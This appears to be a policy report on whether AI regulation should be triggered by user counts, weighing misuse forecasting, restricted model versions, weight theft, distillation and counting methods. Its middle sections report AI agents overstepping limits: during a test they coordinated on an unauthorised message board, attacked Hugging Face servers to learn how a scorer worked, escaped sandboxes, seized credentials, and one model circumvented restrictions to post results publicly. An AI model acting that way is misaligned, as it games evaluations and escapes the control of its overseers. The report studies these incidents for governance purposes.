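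The researchers tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers used small sets of queries to forecast the results for large ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single most dangerous query were that close.

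A factor of ten is a fairly narrow margin for probabilities that range over many orders of magnitude. The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk from the most dangerous query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard bell-shaped curve to all the test results.

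Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers drew many full answers to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the most dangerous query would succeed in more than half of its tries. They also used the method to forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, again with fairly small errors.

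The paper partly supports the case for a user count, because heavier use does bring out worse behaviour in a fairly regular way. But the forecast depends on the number of attempts at a particular kind of misuse. A thousand people who try 100 times each make as many attempts as one person with a script that tries 100,000 times, yet a user count treats these cases very differently. It also includes the hundreds of millions of people who only want help with an email.

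The forecasts have several limits. Unlike real attackers, the simulated ones did not learn from their failures. The test queries and the later ones came from the same source, so the experiments did not test what happens when users find new uses for a model. The largest forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, far short of billions a day. The models were also from the Claude 3 generation. Even so, a regulator could ask for such a forecast before release, when the number of users is still a guess, and the forecast would reflect the model's safeguards.

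### One model in two versions

Anthropic's two strongest models provide a test case for severe misuse. According to Anthropic's November 9 announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Anthropic makes Fable available to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*, reports that Fable blocks most biology research questions and many cybersecurity-related requests, and passes them to one of Anthropic's Opus models.

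Anthropic has explained why it separates the two. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out that someone who can find a security flaw to fix it can also find it to exploit it. When the first pair came out in June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that without safeguards the model's abilities could be misused to cause serious damage. Anthropic therefore released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

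If a law counts the users of each version separately, it will cover Fable, which passes most dangerous requests to a different model, but miss Mythos. Mythos has few users by the standards of any user threshold. The June version was approved for over 100 organisations (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). Heim and Koessler note that the EU AI Act presumes a high impact on the EU market at 10,000 registered business users in the Union. The organisations approved in June were American, so they would not have counted towards that number.

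On June 12, three days after both models launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to them, citing national security. It partly reversed the order about two weeks later. The order concerned what the models could do rather than how many people used them.

A drafter can partly close the gap by counting the users of the underlying model, so that Fable's users would bring Mythos under the law as well. This works only while a popular version exists. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says that in April 2026 the company gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Fable 5 did not appear until June. For about two months, Anthropic's most capable model had few users and no public version, so a user threshold would not have covered it however the law defined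 a model.

### Whether vetting makes up for the missing safeguards

A defender of user counts can reply that a threshold that misses Mythos does little harm, because the model's users are the people least likely to misuse it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires proof of identity from individuals and registration details from organisations. Anthropic normally keeps data on what approved users do, to look for misuse. Organisations that want to use the model for authorised attacks on their own systems must carry out background checks and may approve at most 75 users. For tests on systems such as power grids, the limit is 25, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

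To assess the reply, we can split q into the chance that a user attempts serious misuse and the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards. Vetting lowers the chance of an attempt, but looser safeguards raise the chance that an attempt succeeds. The table uses invented numbers for two versions of a model, and its last column shows what would happen if the company skipped the vetting.

| | Public version | Restricted, vetted users | Restricted, unvetted users |
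|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a user attempts serious misuse | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Expected successes | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one success | 63% | 5% | 39% |

On these numbers, the reply is right about the vetted version. Each of its users is 50 times as likely as a public user to succeed in serious misuse, but the public version has a thousand times as many users, so the vetted version's total risk is much lower. The severity of each success should be similar, because someone who gets past the public version's safeguards reaches the same underlying model.

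In the last column, the lack of vetting makes the risk about eight times as high, but a user count would miss this because the number of users is the same. The risk could be even higher, since a model known for weak safeguards would attract people who want to misuse it. If one user in 1,000 attempted misuse, the expected number of successes would be five, more than for the public version. A threshold of 1 million users would exempt both the careful company and the careless one. Developers of open-weight models can't vet their users or count them all.

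Vetting also becomes weaker as access widens. The lowest tier of Anthropic's programme, for defensive work, has no default limit on users and is open to individuals with an ordinary paid subscription. The company aims to decide on those applications within two days. Vetting applicants also does little to stop an intruder who takes over an approved account. Evidently for this reason, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods even for the lowest tier from December 15, 2026.

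An approved security firm may use Mythos on a customer's behalf, but under the programme's rules the customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never sends the model a request. Counting such customers as users would raise the figure without adding anyone who could misuse the model directly. To assess misuse risk, a regulator would learn more from how many people can prompt the model, who they are, and which requests the provider blocks.

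## Check for risks that arise without users: misalignment and theft

The formulas for accidents and misuse both give a risk of zero for a model without users, but such a model can still pose risks from misalignment and theft. In July 2026, a model that no customer had used led an attack on another company.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Each agent was a copy of a model that worked through a task on its own with software tools. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up or joined an unauthorised message board. By July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken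 part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. The test's designers had accidentally made some of the tasks impossible. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly assumed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

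OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The poor test and the models' misaligned behaviour both contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, and neither depends on how many customers a model has. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, and it had given them hacking tasks. But nobody told the agents to attack the company, and they joined in despite recognising that this went beyond their tasks.

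Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 records of agents' work. Each record was so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The number of agents and the account of their motives are therefore estimates, but both companies confirm that the attack happened.

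### Whether the model had been released

Two models took part in the attack. OpenAI attributes most of it to an internal research model that it never intended to release and that only a small number of its staff used. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale at the time and accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol in the test had fewer safeguards than the version sold to customers.

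A law that counted each model's users would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol, if enough people used it, but missed the model that did most of the damage. If the law had instead counted each company's users, ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have put OpenAI over any plausible threshold, and the law could then have imposed duties on every model the company trained.

That would have worked only because OpenAI also runs a popular product. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. A company with such a plan could train a very dangerous model without ever reaching a user threshold. The internal model in the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a trigger based on training compute would have been more likely to cover it.

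### Agents as a measure of exposure

For misalignment, the number of times a model runs is a better starting point than the number of people who use it. If runs are independent, the formula for the chance of at least one misuse also applies here, with runs inside and outside the company in place of users. Suppose each run has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a serious unauthorised act. If a company runs 50,000 agents in an internal test of a model with no outside users, the chance of at least one such act is 39%.

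But the July agents were far from independent. They shared discoveries, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A thousand agents that can communicate may be more dangerous than a thousand working separately, and the formula understates the harm they can do.

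The value of p may also be higher inside a company than outside. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the July activity as unsafe. If those safeguards make a serious act 100 times less likely per run, a public service would need 5 million runs to reach the same 39% chance as the internal test with 50,000. A popular service passes 5 million runs quickly, so release may still be risky. But a model can be at its most dangerous per run when it has no users, because its developer has turned the safeguards off or has not built them yet.

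OpenAI has an interest in saying its products are safer than its tests suggest, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine how well its safeguards worked.

### Danger during training and internal use

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before or without public release. Staff may use the model to write code, run experiments or solve research problems, often giving it access to systems that customers cannot reach.

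OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's tests before internal deployment missed some unwanted behaviour that appeared only when a limited group of staff used the model. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results on the company's internal Slack. The model also found a public contest's instructions to post results on the code-sharing site GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a way around its restrictions, found one and posted the results publicly.

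OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries built on it. The harm was small because the leaked secret was only a better way to train a small language model. But OpenAI could not take the information back, even though the model had no outside users.

OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and it judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. A few staff users were enough to expose the problem and test a fix, so some monitoring duties could sensibly begin with the first internal user.

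Problems can arise even earlier, during training. OpenAI traced the first messages between agents to training runs in May 2026, two months before the attack. By late May some agents had reached the internet without permission. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. By then it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold.

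A second pause, in training and evaluating OpenAI's most capable models, lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The public learned of the pause on September 25. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites over the summer.

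During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Under a law based on user numbers, holding back a model for safety reasons would also keep it outside the law.

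Other developers have had incidents too. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents and suspended some riskier forms of training for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says that Meta had reported similar escapes during internal tests.

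The same article describes tests in which the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Most came from the restricted Mythos 5, and two came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on general sale. A regulator relying on user counts would have expected the opposite, but the comparison means little without the number of test runs for each model.

These reports come mostly from companies that chose to disclose incidents, so the reports can't show how common such behaviour is. A company that looks harder will find more incidents, as with banned accounts. But a single well-documented case is enough to show that misalignment can be dangerous before release.

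### How the law treats internal deployment

The EU AI Act has a gap for risks that arise without users. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own product counts as having placed the model on the market. The exception is a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

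OpenAI's internal research model would probably have fallen outside the Act's main safety duties, since OpenAI never meant to release it and the attack happened during a test. It is less clear whether those duties would cover an unreleased model that writes much of the code for a public product. A regulator could argue that this work is essential to the product, and the developer could reply that its customers never interact with the model. A drafter who wants to cover internal deployment should say so in the law itself rather than in a recital.

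California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models. They must also send the state regular summaries of those assessments. These duties depend on training compute and revenue, so they can apply to a developer with no users.

The Californian law covers only a narrow range of harm. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The July attack seems to have done much less harm, so a developer might conclude that similar behaviour lies outside its assessment, unless it treats a small incident as a warning of a larger one.

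In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made the general case for such rules. They argued that companies might keep their most capable systems in-house and use them to speed up their own research. Outsiders would then know less about the most important models than about any others. Under a user-count trigger, a company could increase its lead for months without taking on any new duties.

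OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after the company announced its September pause, goes further than either law. It argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning before they continue it. (Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is the stage at which the agents had first exchanged messages in May.) A regulator can't tie this duty to the number of users, because it has to apply before anyone knows whether the model will have any.

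### Why weights are worth stealing before release

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^26 calculations costs $70 million. The thief still needs computers to run the model, but running one copy costs far less than training it.

A model's weights are worth stealing from the day training ends, and a partly trained version may be worth stealing even earlier. The weights are probably most valuable when new, because a thief gains whatever the model can do beyond existing open-weight models, and this advantage shrinks as other developers catch up. User numbers usually start at zero and grow after release, so a user threshold could impose security duties only after the period when the weights are most worth stealing.

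The standard reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for the research institute RAND in 2024. They defined five security levels by the attackers each should keep out. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the most capable states that make the theft a top priority. They judged that no company could yet reach the highest level and that reaching it would require government help. Anthropic introduced stricter protection for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but its policy still did not require the company to withstand state programmes that specifically targeted it.

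OpenAI's account of summer 2026 provides more recent evidence on one company. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by agents in a test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weakness. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents found a new way out the next day. On July 19 agents running on a different internal model gained control of part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure and obtained credentials for the service that stores its secrets.

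Unlike these agents, which started inside OpenAI's research systems, a thief would first have to break in or recruit an employee, but would then want much the same access. The episode suggests that an intruder who got into one of the world's leading AI companies in mid-2026 could have gone unrecognised for days.

OpenAI then had to secure the models themselves. It reported locking down the weights of the internal model's family by July 23, but on July 29 it found and shut down another saved version. If a company needs six more days to find every copy of a dangerous model, it will also struggle to protect them all.

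The best-known losses of weights were leaks by people or organisations with authorised access. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In early 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. In both cases, the relevant number was how many people or organisations held a copy of the weights. That number does not grow when more customers send questions to a model on its developer's servers.

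A drafter concerned about theft can count those holders or impose security duties on every developer whose model exceeds a certain size. The revoked US order required developers to report how they protected the weights of models above a compute threshold, and the EU's cybersecurity duty also depends mainly on compute. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) proposes that governments require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Responsibility would then depend on control of a system, regardless of how many people use it.

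### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by sending the model a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. This method is called distillation. Developers often use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, but using it on another company's model against that company's terms is a form of theft.

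Copying a model by questioning it differs from stealing its weights in two ways. The copy is only an imitation, which may do well on the tasks the questions covered and poorly on others. The copier also needs a working service to question, so this risk can't arise before the developer gives someone access. A user count might therefore seem more useful here than for stolen weights.

The number of users is also of little use for judging the risk that competitors will copy a model through its outputs, because the copier can create the accounts itself. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of fewer than 700 per account. A new service with only those accounts would be far below a threshold of 1 million users while competitors copied much of its model's ability.

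A large user base may help someone copy a model, because 24,000 accounts are easier to hide among tens of millions than among 50,000. A restricted release should make copying harder, at least if the company verifies its customers' identities. But a copier wants good answers, so they will choose a capable model over a popular one. To detect copying, a regulator would want data on unusual volumes of requests and groups of related accounts, which a monthly total of users does not show.

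If the imitation succeeds, its developer can release the copy without the original's safeguards. The original provider's user count won't include the copy's users.

### Whether adoption makes misalignment worse

The evidence so far supports Heim and Koessler's claim that user numbers may not correlate with misalignment or with theft before deployment. But the claim is too simple if we care about the size of the harm as well as its origin. The way OpenAI divides its safeguards by stage suggests this. It focuses mainly on containment during research and on close monitoring during internal deployment. For public release, it aims to protect against misuse and misalignment "at scale".

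Suppose two companies release the same model, which has a hidden tendency to disobey instructions in rare situations. One company has 10,000 users and the other has 100 million. If their customers use the model in similar ways, the second company's copies will encounter those situations 10,000 times as often. They will also have access to many more email accounts, code repositories and company systems. In this comparison, the user count is a good guide to how much damage the model could do.

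The comparison depends on what people let the model do. A thousand engineers who let it change the software of banks or power companies give it far more power than a hundred million people who ask it for recipes. An internal model may have the most power, because it can work on its developer's security systems and on later models. If it introduces a flaw into its successor, the harm may later reach many users, even though only a few staff used the original model.

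Popular models are also harder to withdraw. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, but so many users complained that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. OpenAI would presumably have resisted the complaints if GPT-4o had escaped its control. But a company would have stronger reasons to hesitate before withdrawing a model if hospitals, banks and government offices relied on it and the evidence against it was unclear.

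The internal model behind the July attack was easier to stop because it had no paying customers. OpenAI ended all training and use of it on July 25, five days after linking its agents to the attack. The US government's June order against Anthropic's new models came three days after their release, before many customers could have come to depend on them. An order to withdraw a model that millions of businesses had used for two years would do far more damage, so a regulator might wait longer for proof.

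In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that adoption itself could cause the loss of control. They note that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI gradually takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People may also find it harder to resist, because their labour no longer gives them bargaining power.

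This could happen without any model escaping or attacking anyone. People could lose influence over the result even if each company adopts AI because it is cheaper and each model does what its owner asks. The process could also reinforce itself, because companies that gain from replacing people would have more money to influence politics, and governments that depend less on their citizens would have less reason to stop them.

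One objection is that obedient AI systems would help people notice that they are losing influence and defend themselves. Voters could use them to follow what governments do, and workers could use them to organise. But individuals may see the problem and still be unable to stop it. A company that refuses to automate may lose its customers to one that does, even if the owners of both would prefer less automation. The strength of this reply depends on whether governments can agree on limits before they come to rely on AI themselves.

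*Gradual Disempowerment* treats adoption as central, but it offers little support for a user threshold for individual models, because the risk it describes depends on how much work and decision-making people hand over across the whole economy. As with shared political slants, several models with mid-sized user bases could together have the same effect as one with a very large user base. A company that replaces its entire staff with AI may also count as a single business user, or as none if it runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

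Wide adoption of an individual model is a reason to add duties after release, such as a plan for withdrawing the model without cutting off the services that depend on it. A user count is a suitable trigger for such a duty because withdrawal gets harder as more people and businesses depend on the model. Duties to contain a model during tests, monitor its internal use and protect its weights have to begin earlier, while the user count is still zero.

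## Decide what to count and who reports it

A user count can still work as a trigger for duties that concern accidents, common misuse or the withdrawal of a popular model. The law then has to define who counts as a user, what they must be using, over what period and where. Any of these choices can change the total as much as years of growth would.

### Who counts as a user

The EU AI Act lists business users and end users separately among its criteria for systemic risk. Organisations are easier to count because each usually has a contract and pays a bill. But a two-person design studio and a bank with 50,000 staff each count as one, so the number of organisations is a poor guide to how many people a faulty answer could reach. For accidents and bias, a drafter should count people. Organisations are a better unit for a duty to plan a model's withdrawal, because their services would stop working.

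Röttger and colleagues count only people who give the model an input themselves. They exclude anyone who merely reads an article a model wrote or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. Without that limit, they argue, every internet user would count as a user of the major models, and the number would be meaningless. The limit also excludes people such as loan applicants, whom a model may assess even if they never use it.

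The next choice is between registered and active users. Few people delete old accounts, so the number of registered users keeps rising even when a service is losing customers. Suppose an app gains a million new accounts every month, and each newcomer stops using it after two months. After two years it has 24 million registered users but only 2 million active ones. Both of the AI Act's user criteria refer to registered users, which are a worse measure of current exposure than active users.

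An active user is someone who does something within a set period. Röttger and colleagues propose counting people who send more than N requests in a period T. They suggest a month for T. They don't give an exact number for N, but suggest it should be above one, to exclude people who try a model once, and low enough to include casual users.

A court case about the pornography site Stripchat depended on a similar choice. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Technius, which runs Stripchat, reported 31.8 million after removing "bounce" visits, in which the visitor leaves almost at once. The European Commission put the number at about 62 million, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*, and the EU's General Court accepted its method. InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto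 T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) dates the judgment to October 14, 2026.

The two sides agreed on the underlying traffic data. In *Statement in Intervention*, written for the free-speech group Article 19 in support of the Commission, Husovec (2024) argued that only the discount for bounce visits was in dispute, and that the Act gave no basis for it. The discount halved the total. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a bounce visitor is someone who asks a single question and never comes back. A drafter can avoid this dispute by writing into the law the minimum number of requests needed to count as a user.

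The Digital Services Act averages monthly users over six months, which smooths out seasonal peaks. This suits a social network that lasts for decades but is slow for AI models. A model with 60 million monthly users from release would not reach a six-month average of 45 million until its fifth month.

### Model, version or product

Röttger and colleagues want a separate count for each model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, rather than for a product such as ChatGPT. If a law counts every dated version as a separate model, a provider can spread 30 million users over three nearly identical versions and report 10 million for each. Counting all versions built on the same trained base as one model would prevent this.

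Some products, such as Fable 5.2, also pass requests from one model to another, and the user may not notice. The provider's logs can record which model answered each request, but the count still depends heavily on N. Suppose a product has 10 million users who each send 30 requests a month, and it passes a random tenth of all requests to a larger model. The larger model then has this many users:

| Minimum number of requests answered by the larger model | Users of the larger model |
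|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 million |
| 2 | 8.2 million |
| 6 | 0.7 million |

Counting the users of the product avoids this problem. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that the Commission did this on August 31, 2026, when it made ChatGPT the first chatbot to fall under the Digital Services Act. The Commission applied the Act's rules for search engines, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. The designation covers the service, whichever models OpenAI runs behind it, but would not cover the same models in another company's product.

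What to count should therefore depend on the duty that the count triggers. Counting a product's users suits duties that the company running the service can meet, such as warning users or reporting incidents, while counting a model's users suits duties that only the developer can meet, such as retraining a biased model.

A single product can be too broad a unit to count. In January 2026 the Commission brought WhatsApp under the stricter rules because its Channels feature, which lets people broadcast to a wide audience, had reached the threshold. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) explains that WhatsApp combines this broadcasting service with private messaging. AI features inside older software also need their own user count. If 100 million people use a word processor and 5 million of them use its writing assistant, the assistant's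 model has 5 million users.

Finally, the definition must specify where the counted users are. Röttger and colleagues expect that an EU rule would have to count users in the EU, and they consider this relatively easy for the metrics they propose. A national count suits concerns about public opinion but is poorly suited to concerns about misuse, because an attacker in Brazil can use a model against a hospital in Germany. A regulator concerned with both could ask for national and worldwide figures.

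### Three metrics and a monthly report

How a provider can count depends on how people reach the model. Röttger and colleagues propose one metric for each of three routes:

| Route | What the provider counts | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| App or website with registration | Registered users who send the model more than N requests in a period | Easy to track and report; providers probably track it already; one account is usually one person | Someone has to choose N and the period |
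| App or website without registration | Unique IP addresses that send more than N requests | Easy to track and report; providers probably track it to some extent | One person may use several addresses or a VPN; someone has to choose N and the period |
| API | API users who make more than N requests | Easy to track and report; providers probably track it already | One API user may serve many people; someone has to choose N and the period |

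An IP address identifies an internet connection, so counting addresses can also understate the number of users. Thousands of people at an office or university may share one address and be counted as one user.

For APIs, Röttger and colleagues also considered counting API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. They rejected this because one customer can create many keys and a key isn't tied to a particular model. They rejected counting requests because one customer can send a great many. Their preferred metric can still be far too low, and they admit the size of the error is hard to estimate.

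They would solve this by collecting figures from every company that makes the model available to users, whether or not it trained the model. A company that builds a chat app on another firm's API would report the app's users, which would fill the gap in the API figure. Each month, every company would send the regulator a standard file with one line per model and a column for each of the three metrics. The regulator would add up the figures for each model and compare the total with the trigger.

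Providers with few users would not have to report. Röttger and colleagues suggest a cut-off in the thousands of users, counted across all of a provider's models, and expect hundreds of providers to exceed it. They prefer this to a cut-off based on staff or revenue because a small company can have many users. Once a provider had started reporting, it would continue until it could show that it had fallen below the cut-off.

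Nobody yet knows how many providers there are or how many people use each model. Röttger and colleagues therefore suggest that reporting could start several months before the regulator fixes the exact thresholds. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports. A new law should explicitly grant this power and extend it to companies that host other developers' models, because those developers may have no contract with the hosts.

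Röttger and colleagues reject public data, such as how often people download a model from Hugging Face or search for its name, because these figures measure popularity rather than use. Someone may download a model and never run it, or download it once and serve a million people. The figures also can't show how many users are in the EU or when use has fallen below a threshold. Some don't exist for closed models, and companies could easily manipulate others.

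Röttger and colleagues reject surveys because people often don't know which model they are using, let alone which version, and because a large representative survey every month would be expensive. The second reason is weaker, because a random sample of 10,000 people from the EU's population of about 450 million would estimate the number of users of a product with 5 million users with a margin of error of about 1 million. Röttger and colleagues accept that surveys might give reasonable figures for products or families of models. Surveys are therefore a reasonable way to check user numbers under a law that counts products.

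### Why one app is easy to count and a model is hard

Heim and Koessler rate user numbers "high" for ease of measurement, and Röttger and colleagues agree that anyone who runs an app can easily get a good estimate of its users. But Röttger and colleagues call measuring a model's reach difficult. The difficulty comes from adding up one model's users across every company that offers it.

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model. Its own app has 3 million monthly users, and it sells API access to 2,000 customers, one of which runs a service with 5 million users. Three outside companies also host the model. One runs a chat site with 1.5 million users, and the other two sell API access to 500 customers each. An unknown number of companies run private copies for their staff. Each party can see only part of this:

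| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3 million app users, 2,000 API customers, and download figures | The people its customers serve, the hosts' users, and private copies |
| Largest API customer | Its own 5 million users | Everyone else |
| Host with a chat site | Its own 1.5 million users | Everyone else |
| Hosts that sell API access | 500 customers each | The people those customers serve |
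| Company with a private copy | Its own staff | Everyone else |

If asked how many users its model has, the developer would honestly answer about 3 million. Under the reporting plan, the regulator would add the 5 million and the 1.5 million to that and get 9.5 million. The 3,000 API customers hardly affect the total.

That sum may be too high because some people may use more than one of these services. If everyone who uses the developer's app or the chat site also uses the largest customer's service, the model has only 5 million users. The sum may also be too low. If each of the other 2,999 API customers serves 1,000 people and the cut-off for reporting is 5,000 users, none of them reports, and the count misses nearly 3 million users. If 5,000 companies each run a private copy for 400 staff, the count misses another 2 million.

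| Method | Users |
|---|---|
| Developer's own figures | 3.0 million |
| Reported figures, with the greatest possible overlap | 5.0 million |
| Reported figures, with no overlap | 9.5 million |
| Also including small API customers | 12.5 million |
| Also including private copies | 14.5 million |

Nobody could be sure whether the model had crossed a threshold of 10 million users, but this uncertainty would not matter if the threshold were 1 million or 100 million. The regulator should therefore expect difficulty mainly with models whose user counts are close to the threshold.

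Röttger and colleagues think double counting would probably have a negligible effect on the totals. This is plausible for API customers, since there are thousands of them compared with millions of end users. It is less convincing for people who use the same model in a phone app at home and in a different product at work. A survey could help by asking people which of the listed products they use, even if they don't know which models run them.

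### Private copies and agents

Röttger and colleagues would count the staff of a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but not individuals who run one for themselves. They doubt that individuals' copies would add enough people to affect a threshold in the millions, and they think it is impractical to make individuals report. But the cut-off that exempts small providers also exempts most companies with private copies. The regulator may not know that companies above the cut-off have a copy, and may have to rely on them to report themselves.

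When an app runs a model directly on people's phones, the phones need not send requests to a server, so the app's maker may have no log to count active users from. The law could let the maker report the number of people who opened the app's AI feature in a month, if the app records it, or the number of phones that still have the app installed.

AI agents cause a different problem because one person can run many of them. Suppose an engineer runs 300 agents, and each sends the model 2,000 requests a day. Together they send 600,000 requests a day, as many as 60,000 people would send at ten each. A count of people shows one user. If each agent has its own account, a count of accounts shows 300, which is wrong as a number of people and still far too low as a measure of activity.

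Husovec explains that platform law requires companies to find a way to exclude visits by machines. This makes sense for a shop or a social network, where the concern is what people see. For AI models, excluding agents would remove some of the riskiest use from the count.

### Requests and computing power

A regulator could count requests instead of people. The formula for accidents multiplies the number of users by the uses per user, and a count of requests gives that product directly. The count also includes requests from agents. Röttger and colleagues object that one user may send many requests. This objection applies to bias, where the number of people influenced matters, but not to accidents, because each request is another chance of an accident regardless of who sends it.

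Requests are also easier to add up, provided that only the company running the model reports them. In the invented example, the developer can see every request from its app and from all 2,000 API customers, including those from the service with 5 million users. Four reports, one from the developer and one from each of the three hosts, would cover everything except the private copies. The regulator wouldn't count any request twice or have to find thousands of small customers.

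The weakness of this measure is that it counts a request for a synonym the same as one that starts ten hours of programming. Counting tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, would partly correct for this. However, token counts don't measure what the model has permission to do, and a long novel uses more tokens than a short command to delete a database.

A regulator could also measure the computing power a company uses to run the model for its users. As a rule of thumb, a standard language model needs about two calculations per parameter for each token. Producing a trillion tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^22 calculations with a 10-billion-parameter model, and ten times as many with a 100-billion-parameter model. The larger model would reach a threshold on this measure much sooner, even if people used both equally. More efficient software would also reduce the figure without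 reducing use.

Computing power has the advantage that regulators could, in principle, check it against data centres' records. The revoked US order included a reporting rule for large computing clusters, and Heim and Koessler point out that companies can use these clusters to run models as well as train them. However, the size of a cluster shows how much a company could run, but not how much of that capacity goes to a particular model.

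The number of people remains the right measure for bias and influence on opinion. Requests or tokens would be a better measure for accidents and common misuse, and a drafter could ask providers to report them in the same monthly file.

### Disputes over counts in platform law

Companies already count their own users under the Digital Services Act. The Act allows the Commission to set a counting method, but Euronews (2025) reported in March that it had not done so, so figures could differ between companies. Even Husovec, who supported the Commission against Stripchat, wrote that it should prepare a common method once it had enough evidence.

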